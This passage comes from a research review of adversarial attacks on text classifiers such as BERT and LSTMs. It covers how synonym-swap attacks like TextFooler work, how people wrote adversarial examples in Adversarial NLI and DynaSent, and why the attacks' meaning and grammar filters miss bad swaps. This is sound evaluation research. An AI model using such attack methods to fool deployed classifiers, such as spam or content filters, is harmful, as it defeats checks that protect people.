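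| TextFooler | Rate the grammar from 1 to 5 | Film reviews fell from 4.22 to 4.01, sentence pairs from 4.50 to 4.27 |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | Label film reviews altered to fool a CNN | 93% correct, compared with 98% for the originals |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | Rate from 1 to 5 how likely it is that a machine modified the text (same reviews) | Average of 2.50, compared with 1.80 for the originals |

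If keeping the label is the only condition, the label checks are good evidence that most of the attacks' breaks are valid. Multiplying the genetic attack's success rate by the share of matching answers gives 0.97 × 0.923 ≈ 0.90. The same calculation for TextFooler gives about 0.89 for short film reviews against the LSTM and 0.81 for sentence pairs against BERT.

The evidence that the attacks preserved meaning is much weaker. Alzantot and Sharma described the difference between the texts as small, but the average rating of 2.23 is closer to the middle of their scale (2.5) than to "very similar". TextFooler scored higher, but its raters judged similarity, which Morris and colleagues consider a misleading test of meaning. When Morris and colleagues later asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average answer for both attacks was below "agree".

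The synonym attacks' success rates are also not directly comparable with the much lower 26% that Ribeiro and colleagues' program achieved on film reviews in 2018. The 26% counted only texts that had passed the raters' meaning check, while the synonym attacks' rates counted every text that fooled the classifier and passed the attacks' automatic filters. The researchers checked a sample of those texts afterwards.

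Jin and colleagues' raters also did not see the film reviews that had fooled BERT. They judged reviews altered to fool the LSTM, and fooling it took slightly fewer changes (14.9% of the words, compared with 16.7% for BERT). The only successful attacks on BERT that they judged were altered sentence pairs.

### Why a near word may not be a synonym

Counter-fitting improves word vectors, but the distance between two vectors still isn't a test of whether the words are synonyms. After counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are related to it but not synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues also listed word pairs that their best vectors had wrongly treated as similar. Counter-fitting fixed "sunset" and "sunrise", but "bride" and "groom" still scored as far too similar, and so did "breakfast" and "dinner".

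Each word also has only one vector, even if it has several meanings. TextFooler, which turned "surprisingly romantic" into "surprisingly sappy", also changed "ride" to "motorbike" in the same film review. The words are related, since people ride motorbikes, and both are nouns, so the swap passed the filters. But the reviewer meant the experience of watching the film, and "a surprisingly sappy motorbike" makes no sense. Jin and colleagues give a similar example, in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" overlap only in the sense of giving evidence.

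Swapping in a near-synonym can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues warn about replacing "kid" with "girl". From "a kid with red hat is running", it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. A model that changed its answer after this swap would be right, but the swap would still count as a successful attack.

The sentence-similarity check is meant to catch such errors, and it removes some bad substitutes. One review compared a film to "melrose place", an American television series. TextFooler changed this to "melrose mise" without the check and "melrose spot" with it. The second phrase is better English, but neither names the series.

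The check is weaker on short texts. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on film reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on sentence pairs. Jin and colleagues explain that the sentence vectors are less sensitive to changes in meaning when sentences are short. TextAttack's version skips the check on texts of fewer than 15 words.

Jin and colleagues describe comparing each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode and TextAttack both compare it with the version just before the latest swap. Under that rule, every swap can pass the check while the text moves steadily further from the original.

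### What the results meant for BERT in 2019

Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT's robustness was only apparent. Its accuracy was high on ordinary tests but fell under attack by an amount they called unprecedented. They described their altered texts as grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals, which made the errors look like failures by the model. Ren and colleagues, who attacked CNNs and LSTMs, argued that such weaknesses limit the use of these models in tasks like spam filtering and fake news detection.

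Jin and colleagues argued that a few keywords determine a model's answer. To test TextFooler's ranking of words by importance, they made it choose words at random while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler chose the most important words. This is good evidence that BERT's errors depended on particular words. But people reading a short review often rely on the same words, so the ranking leads TextFooler to replace the words for which a poor synonym is most likely to change the meaning.

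Most of the breaks on long film reviews were specific to one model. The LSTM correctly labelled 85.1% of the altered reviews that had fooled BERT, and BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. Breaks on sentence pairs fooled other models more often. The other two models correctly labelled only 58.2% and 54.6% of the pairs that had fooled BERT. The Melbourne team's pairs in the 2017 contest had also worked best on the network they were tuned to.

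Training on altered texts did little to make the models more robust. Alzantot and Sharma added 1,000 of their altered texts to the LSTM's training data. The retrained model labelled nearly all of them correctly but was no more robust to new attacks. Jin and colleagues had slightly more success, raising BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues later repeated the film-review test with five training runs and found no significant improvement, so the earlier gain may have been due to chance.

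## Failures that free human writing found and search did not, 2018–2020

Around 2019, three projects asked people to write freely against a model. They collected thousands of breaks, many of which the automatic attacks of the period couldn't have produced under their own rules. There is much less evidence that people also found breaks that a program could have reached but missed. Writing attacks by hand can look slow, since a program can try thousands of synonym swaps on one review. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues called manual attacks "time-consuming and impractical" and hoped that researchers would automate them. Their example of a manual attack was Jia and Liang's attack on reading systems, although a program had written most of its distracting sentences.

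### How people wrote the breaks

*Trick Me If You Can* used Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which someone reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The project recruited 115 writers, mainly from the Quizbowl community, who wrote 1,213 questions. As they typed, a web page showed the target model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most affected its answer. One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, an archivist who appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the model answered correctly. After the writer replaced Pohl's name with his job and mentioned a dispute over who wrote a musical theme, the model answered "Frédéric Chopin".

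Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowd workers attack models that judge whether a claim follows from a short passage. Each writer received a passage and a label ("definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither) and had to write a claim that fit the label but that the model would label differently. Writers saw the model's confidence after each try, and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger target model on the collected claims.

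In *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers attacked a RoBERTa model that labelled sentences positive, negative or neutral. They had ten tries, and most started from a real sentence from the review site Yelp, which they could edit freely. Five other people labelled each result.

| Study | Target model | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% |
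| *Adversarial NLI*, round 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| *DynaSent* | RoBERTa | not reported | about 19% |

These rates are much lower than those of the synonym attacks, but the two aren't comparable. Each percentage here is a share of all the texts collected, so a writer who succeeds on the fourth try adds three failures and one success. TextFooler can make dozens of queries on one review and record one success and no failures.

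In *Adversarial NLI*, the checks rejected 38% of the apparent breaks in the first round and about half in the other two. The raw success rate therefore overstates how often human writers succeed, too.

*Trick Me If You Can* has no such rate, because writers could submit questions that didn't fool the model. The researchers measured accuracy instead. One neural model that nobody had attacked answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 32.4% of those from the first round of writing. The new questions weren't harder for people. On 60 questions of each kind, experienced players answered 89.7% of the new ones correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new ones earlier.

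### Failures outside the search space

Potts and colleagues showed their writers how the task worked by changing "The team did a great job" to "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted." The new sentence is negative, but a model that relies on "great job" will still classify it as positive.

TextFooler and the genetic attack couldn't make this edit, which lengthens the original from six words to eleven, because they replace each word with exactly one other word. Ribeiro and colleagues' paraphrasing program can add words, but it accepts only texts it scores as equivalent in meaning, and this edit reverses the meaning.

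Even if one of these attacks produced the sentence, it wouldn't count as a break. The attacks stop when the model's answer changes, because they are designed on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Here the model's answer stays the same although the correct label changes, so the attack would record a failed attempt and keep searching. Most of Ohio State's pairs in the 2017 contest would have had the same problem.

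Whether a swap attack can find a break also depends on the starting text. If a review already said "The host did a fantastic job of making me feel unwanted", swapping "fantastic" for "great" would give "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted", and the correct label would still be negative. But a person would have had to write the sarcastic review first, because a swap attack can only vary the texts it is given and can't add new kinds of sentence.

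This makes it harder to sort the breaks in the other two studies, where people usually wrote new text instead of editing existing text. The researchers did sort samples by what a reader must do to answer correctly. The last column below is a judgement about whether a synonym or paraphrase attack could produce the break from a plainer version of the text.

| What the reader has to do | Share | Within reach of an attack? |
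|---|---|---|
| **Quiz questions** | | |
| Recognise a reworded clue | 38% | Yes, if it can rewrite phrases |
| Use a clue missing from the training data | 26% | No, it adds a fact |
| Reason in several steps | 25% | No |
| Combine familiar clues | 15% | No |
| Ignore a clue that suggests the wrong type of answer | 7% | No, someone has to add or move the clue |
| Calculate or use logic | 5% | No |
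| **Claims about a passage** | | |
| Use outside knowledge or further reasoning | 58% | Rarely |
| Work with numbers, dates or ages | 27% | Rarely, since a new number usually changes the claim |
| Handle wordplay, reordering or implied meaning | 23% | Reordering only |
| Recognise synonyms, antonyms and similar links | 22% | Synonyms only |
| Handle negation, conjunctions or comparisons | 22% | Rarely |
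| Follow names and pronouns | 17% | Rarely |

The quiz figures come from a sample of 100 questions, and the other figures come from 500 claims in each of three rounds. One text can appear in several rows. Rewording was the most common feature of the sampled quiz questions, but 62% of them didn't have it, so something else made those questions difficult.

One question asks for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. A reader has to connect the speech to the Lincoln Memorial and then to Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered "Martin Luther King Jr." Another asks for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The model answered with the name of the battle instead of 450. Swapping synonyms in an ordinary clue about Lincoln or the number 450 would not produce these questions.

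*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a larger analysis, also found that claims in *Adversarial NLI* most often required outside knowledge. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 claims in the development sets. Between 58% and 64% of the claims in each round required knowledge or reasoning beyond the text. A second expert tagged 200 claims and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about broad categories.

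The passages influenced what people wrote. The share of claims that depended on numbers fell from 41% in the first round to 20% in the third. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, where opening lines are full of dates, while the third added news, fiction and other sources. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the claims about Wikipedia passages and only 3.5% of those about fiction. Williams and colleagues thought training on earlier rounds might have made the models better with numbers, but the change in sources could also explain the drop. The percentages show what these writers tried with these passages, and another set could give a different ranking.

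Potts and colleagues describe two frequent strategies, though they didn't count types of failure. Some writers mixed praise with criticism, while others reported someone else's praise and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". In both cases the writer typically adds a clause, which a one-for-one word swap can't do. The longer edits people made in the 2018 trial also included such additions.

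### Failures within reach of a search

A few of the human edits look just like the output of a word-swap attack. One quiz writer saw "molecules" highlighted, and the model failed after the writer replaced only that word with "species", which chemists also use for the particles in a reaction.

TextFooler would probably have started with the same word, because it ranks words much as the web page does. But the vector for "species" probably reflects biology more than chemistry, so TextFooler may not have tried the word as a substitute. An attack with a chemistry dictionary could have found the swap easily.

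Paraphrase attacks can produce other rewordings that word swaps cannot. The training questions described suicide as "the taking of one's own life". One writer called it a "self-inflicted method of death", and the model answered "Arthur Miller". A paraphrase attack allows this change because the correct answer stays the same, but the programs available in 2018 were unlikely to find it. The score used by Ribeiro and colleagues penalises long rewrites, and the paraphrase network SCPN damaged nearly all the quiz sentences it rewrote.

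None of the three studies ran a word-swap or paraphrase search on the same texts and target models, so they can show that a program's rules allowed a break, but not that the program would have missed it. A search might have found the same break, or a different one in the same question. The 2018 trial is better evidence on this point because both sides attacked the same inputs, and each missed breaks that the other found.

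### Examples chosen against one model

All three projects collected texts that fooled a particular model, so a low score for that model is partly built in. Suppose two models each get 20% of texts wrong. If a researcher keeps only the texts that the first model gets wrong, that model scores 0% by design. The second model's score is informative because it depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. It would be 80% if the errors were independent and 0% if both models always erred on the same texts.

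BERT scored 0% on the first test set of *Adversarial NLI*, which contains only claims that it had got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%, compared with 90.8% on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill. Some of the failures were therefore specific to BERT, but RoBERTa shared many of them.

The claims written against RoBERTa also fooled BERT. Trained on the same data as in the first round, BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8% on the second and third test sets, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses common to this class of model. Nobody had written the claims to fool GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, but Williams and colleagues note that it also did little better than chance on these test sets.

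Selection still distorts comparisons between models. Nie and colleagues trained three models on the same data, including all three rounds of claims. No writer had attacked one of these models, XLNet.

| Model | Ordinary test (MNLI) | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
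| XLNet | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the claims written against BERT, but by less than one point on those written against RoBERTa. On those claims it also fell behind XLNet, which it had beaten on the other two tests. Choosing a model from the later rounds alone would therefore penalise RoBERTa for having been the target. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, likewise found that texts collected this way lowered scores broadly but hurt the targeted model most.

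*DynaSent* allows a rough estimate of how much difficulty carries over from one model to another. The targeted model scored 33.3 out of 100 on its test set, about 39 points below that model's scores on three older sentiment tests. An earlier RoBERTa model, which the writers hadn't attacked, scored 56.8, which is 15 to 23 points below its scores on the older tests. Around half of the drop affected both models, although the two had the same design and shared much of their training data. Individual human labellers averaged about 90, so the sentences weren't simply unclear.

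The quiz questions written against a search-based system, which matched words with stored text, also fooled the neural models, but those written against a neural model barely affected the search-based system. The researchers' explanation is that the search-based system depends on particular words, while the neural model is more sensitive to phrasing. To fool the search-based system, writers had to remove more of the names that all the models relied on.

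The questions written against the search-based system also caused failures in one of the strongest Quizbowl programs of the time, which no writer had targeted. It had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300 to 30 to a team of similar strength on the new ones. But the program had its own search component, so it may have shared some of the original target's weaknesses.

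The same objection applies to automatic attacks. Zhang and colleagues reported that attacks usually lost much of their effect on models they weren't built for, as TextFooler's did on long film reviews. Attacking several models at once, as Adversarial GLUE later did, reduces the problem.

Researchers disagreed about whether to build tests this way. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts the criticisms of ordinary tests but argues for fixing those tests directly, for example by having experts work with crowd workers and by checking more labels. It opposes building a test from whatever current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes the web platform that Potts and colleagues used, supports that approach and proposes measuring how often people can fool a model.

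That fooling rate avoids the built-in zero because it also counts failed attempts. On Wikipedia passages, it fell from 18.3% in the first round of *Adversarial NLI* to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. This drop is a fair sign that the models improved, as long as the writers remained equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

### Repeated tricks, wrong labels and cost

Writers who find a trick that fools a model tend to reuse it. Among the sentences written from scratch, Potts and colleagues found dozens that reported someone else's praise and then denied it. Writers who were given a real sentence to edit produced longer texts with a more varied vocabulary. Potts and colleagues therefore kept the sentences written from scratch out of their test set.

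Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test sets, so the models never trained on those writers' claims. Their figures suggest that this had a modest effect on scores, though they called the difference negligible. Before training on any of the project's claims, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on the reserved writers' part. After training on all three rounds, it scored 53.7% on the whole set and 49.7% on the reserved writers' part. The gap appeared only after training, which suggests that the model had partly learned the habits of the writers it trained on.

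The wording of the claims also contained clues to their labels. A version of RoBERTa given only the claims scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, only about two points less than the version that also had the passages. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the claims were, but a model given only the claims would score about 33% if the wording contained no clues.

Labelling errors are a more serious risk, because keeping only the texts that fool a model raises the share that are mislabelled. Suppose people label 1,000 sentences positive or negative and get 20 wrong, and a model gives the true answer for 90% of them. The model errs on 98 of the 980 correctly labelled sentences. It also gives the true answer for 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones, but these count as errors because the recorded labels are wrong. Mislabelled sentences make up 2% of the full set but 18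 of the 116 apparent breaks, or about 16%.

Phang and colleagues saw a related effect with AFLite, a program that removes easy examples from a test. The remaining examples included too many texts that human labellers disagreed on.

The checks in *Adversarial NLI* seem to have removed most of the bad labels. Williams and colleagues' expert disagreed with the label in only 2% to 3% of the cases and found about another 3% ambiguous. Checks were even more necessary in *DynaSent*, where 30% of the 18,535 training sentences from this exercise either received a majority verdict of "mixed" or had no majority. Potts and colleagues required at least four of the five labellers to agree on each sentence in the test set.

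Some labels were correct at first and became wrong later. In 2019, one writer claimed that the film *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old, because versions came out in 1978 and 2004. The model answered "definitely incorrect", and the checkers counted this as a break. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so that answer is now correct, but a current model that gave it using today's date would be marked wrong.

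Zhang and colleagues were right that manual attacks take time, but "impractical" was too strong. *Adversarial NLI* collected about 169,000 claims, of which roughly 16,000 were confirmed breaks. A confirmed break took nearly five minutes on average, not counting the checkers' work, and the average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the later ones. A synonym search needs only a computer and, for a short review, sometimes fewer than a hundred queries.

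Adding the human-written claims to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a separate, rule-generated test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on a similar test of negation hardly changed (from 61.9% to 62.2%). By comparison, training BERT on TextFooler's output gave little or no protection even against TextFooler.

### Whether a wider search would have found them

Automatic search missed these failures because of the rules researchers had chosen for it, which they can change. Jia and Liang's program already added whole sentences, and Chen and colleagues' antonym attack later made label-changing edits. *Trick Me If You Can* proposes learning from the human writers, either by copying their tactics or by training a model on their edit histories. A break that only people could find in 2018 might therefore be automated once someone has seen how it works.

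With a wider search space, an attack can no longer rely on the old label still applying, as most attacks did. Synonym swaps usually keep the label, though not always. A program that can add "of making me feel unwanted" has to work out the new label, which usually means it can already do the task, as Gardner and colleagues argued. Otherwise, people have to check the output. With SCPN, someone would have had to read about 33 rewritten quiz sentences to find one that kept all the original information, and then test whether it fooled the model.

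## Checks on the meaning and grammar of automatic attacks, 2020–2023

Synonym attacks change far less of a text than a human writer usually does, but someone still has to check that the original answer is still correct. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, partly because their raters judged its texts similar to the originals. From 2020 to 2023, other researchers repeated such checks with stricter questions. TextFooler and similar attacks did badly when raters judged whether the meaning had changed, but some of them did well when readers only had to give the intended label.

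### Four conditions for an altered text

Earlier studies often mixed several requirements together. Morris and colleagues separated them into four conditions and illustrated all four with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Condition | Altered line that breaks it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning changes |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The edit adds a grammatical error |
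| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters change |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader may suspect an edit |

Which conditions matter depends on what the attacker wants. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. People who download an illegal copy of a document may know it was altered to get past a filter, but they don't care as long as it still says the same thing. Synonym attacks were meant to meet all four conditions, while character attacks allowed bad grammar and paraphrase attacks allowed low overlap.

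### Ratings of TextFooler and the genetic attack

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT and the genetic attack to attack an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each. Crowd workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

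The researchers required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so raters were closer to "not sure" than to "agree" about TextFooler and leaned towards disagreeing about the genetic attack. The two scores can't be compared fairly because each attack had to fool a different model. The raters also disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

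The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program that uses rules to find errors. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 texts, "a" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

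For the last condition, judges saw a mix of original and altered sentences from short film reviews and decided which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. TextFooler produced some obvious failures, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction", but judges still accepted 43% of its sentences as real, compared with 81% of the originals.

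### The same search under stricter rules

Next, Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method but has stricter rules. They based the new limits on human ratings. People judged whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's code.

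With that limit in place, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity and collected ratings again. At a similarity of 0.98, raters agreed on average that the texts kept their original meaning. TFAdjusted and TextFooler measure sentence similarity with different programs, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable. TFAdjusted also rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

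This table compares TextFooler with TFAdjusted. All the attacks are against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning score (1–5) | TextFooler's texts with added grammar errors | Attack success rate | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% | 85.0% → 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% | 93.2% → 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% | 86.6% → 10.6% | 76.0 |
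| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 26.7% | 94.5% → 7.2% | 87.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 20.1% | 95.1% → 14.8% | 80.3 |

The stricter rules improved the texts. Two of the three meaning scores rose above 4, and the third, for Yelp, came close. With these rules, judges could identify altered short reviews only 58.8% of the time.

The new success rates come from rerunning the search under stricter rules, not from filtering TextFooler's texts. The stricter search could reject a text that TextFooler would have accepted and continue, but it rarely found a better one.

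Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on short reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. On the review where both succeeded, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". Several of TextFooler's other successes weren't clear errors by BERT. For example, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "powerful enough" to "pompous enough", and in both cases a reader could reasonably agree with BERT's new label.

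### Which rule made the difference

TFAdjusted has three rules, so the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Rule removed | IMDb | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
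| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for the full attack on MNLI, 14.8% and 14.3%.)

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDb reviews, about as often as the original TextFooler, even though it still had to pass the grammar check and keep the sentence similarity above 0.98. The grammar check made almost no difference once the other two rules were in place.

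The rules also explain TextFooler's apparent lead over the genetic attack, because that lead disappeared when both searches followed TextFooler's rules. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TFAdjusted's stricter rules, the genetic search was again slightly ahead, by 12.0% to 10.6%. That difference could be due to chance, and the genetic search needed about 4,432 queries per review, compared with 27 for TextFooler's search.

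Changing the search method moved the success rate by less than four percentage points under either set of rules, while changing the rules moved it by more than 80. The researchers recommend testing new search methods under existing rules.

### Why the filters miss bad swaps

A substitute taken from a thesaurus can still change a sentence's meaning, because a word's synonyms depend on which of its senses the writer intended. The attack by Ren and colleagues takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but it pools the lists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". The attack can replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, or with "urge", which is a synonym only in another sense.

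Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 swaps that this attack had made in news stories to fool BERT. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense of the word, while 75.4% used one for a different sense. Most of the rest used another form of the same word. A program assigned a sense to each original word, so its mistakes will have put some good swaps in the wrong group. Two senses can also be so close that a synonym for one works for the other. The exact share of bad swaps is uncertain, but an attack that ignores senses will clearly choose many synonyms for the wrong one.

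TextFooler takes its substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, where few of a word's neighbours are synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. WordNet didn't list the remaining 27 or so as related in any of these ways. Chiang and Lee consider most of them unrelated to the original word, but they didn't have people rate them, and some may be acceptable in context.

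An attack's filters are meant to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested how well the word-similarity filter separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes away from the original word, but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.433 against other forms of the same word, because those forms tend to be closer to the original than its synonyms are, so a higher threshold is more likely to keep "recommends" than "commend".

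The sentence-similarity filter was even less useful. Replacing up to ten words in a news story with random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often use a threshold of 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms.

LanguageTool missed many errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news stories in which it had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per story into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors. So although LanguageTool finds no added errors in TFAdjusted's texts, they may still contain some. When Chiang and Lee read some of these texts, they often saw wrong verb forms.

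TextFooler's sentence filter also let the text drift from the original, because it checked each version only against the previous one. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared every version with the original instead, keeping the same thresholds. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. With no sentence filter, the rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so the original filter had stopped very few attacks.

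### Rating one swap at a time

A rater who reads two long texts may overlook a bad substitution. Hauser and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers short fragments with one changed word highlighted and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the change preserved the meaning. They tested TextFooler and the attack by Ren and colleagues, as well as BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to suggest words that fit the context.

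| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Swaps rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") | Estimated share of texts with only valid swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| Ren and colleagues' attack | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

BAE and BERT-Attack did worst because a word that fits the context may mean something quite different from the word it replaces. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit before "film".

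The last column is a calculation and not a rating. If q is the share of single swaps that are valid and p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, the estimate is

share of valid texts ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two about 6%, and a text with three about 1%. Most of the attacked texts had several swaps. The main result, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning, comes from this formula.

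The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But valid swaps may cluster, since some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps were either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's texts would pass. Nobody rated the complete texts, so the 4% is a rough estimate.

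The study also suggests that poor substitutes are so effective because TextFooler tends to pick words that are rare in the classifier's training reviews. On Yelp, the words it removed had appeared a median of 4,240 times in the reviews used to train BERT for this task, compared with 19 times for the words it inserted.

Hauser and colleagues used this to build a defence. They trained BERT on reviews with randomly swapped words, then combined its predictions for eight randomly altered copies of each text. This cut the success rates of the attacks they tested to below 5%. However, the attacks had only searched for texts that fooled BERT without the eight copies. The researchers acknowledge that an attack that queried the whole system might do better.

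### What the annotators of Adversarial GLUE rejected

Wang and colleagues built Adversarial GLUE from five tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They ran automatic attacks on three models and put the successful texts through several filters. A text had to fool all three models, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four gave it the original label.

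Between 86% and 96% of the texts failed, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues summarise this by saying that around 90% of the texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Their own breakdown doesn't support that claim, because most of the texts failed an automatic filter before anyone had read them. These are the figures for word-level attacks on film reviews:

| Outcome | Average of five attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger (typos) |
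|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't fool all three models | 61.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% | 11.1% | 22.4% |
| Annotators disagreed | 8.1% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Annotators chose another label | 3.9% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Share rejected among texts that annotators saw | 53% | 63% | 22% |

Across the five tasks, the annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level texts they saw, which is high but well below 90%. The rate for all successful attacks may be different. The limit on changed words removed some of the worst texts before annotators saw them, which would lower the rejection rate. Requiring a text to fool all three models may have raised it, since an edit that really changes the correct label should change every good model's answer.

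The last two columns support the early argument for character attacks. Annotators rejected 63% of TextFooler's film reviews but only 22% of TextBugger's, which suggests that readers can mentally correct a few typos more easily than a wrong word.

Wang and colleagues then added texts that they call human-crafted. The next table gives the accuracy of four models on each part of the finished test. Two of the four, T5 and DeBERTa, are later models that the attacks hadn't targeted.

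| Part of the test | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | | | | |
| Word-level attacks (average of five types) | 40% | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| Rewritten sentences | 45% | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| Added web addresses or irrelevant statements | 24% | 42% | 42% | 47% |
| **"Human-crafted"** | | | | |
| Templates about time and negation | 16% | 38% | 69% | 45% |
| Templates about numbers | 23% | 28% | 23% | 52% |
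| Jia and Liang's distracting sentences | 11% | 35% | 53% | 54% |
| Claims from *Adversarial NLI* | 13% | 17% | 17% | 23% |

Models generally did worst on the human-crafted texts. But this group includes templates filled in by a program, as well as Jia and Liang's sentences, which a program mostly wrote. Only the claims from *Adversarial NLI* were written freely by people, and they were the hardest part for every model in the table except BERT.

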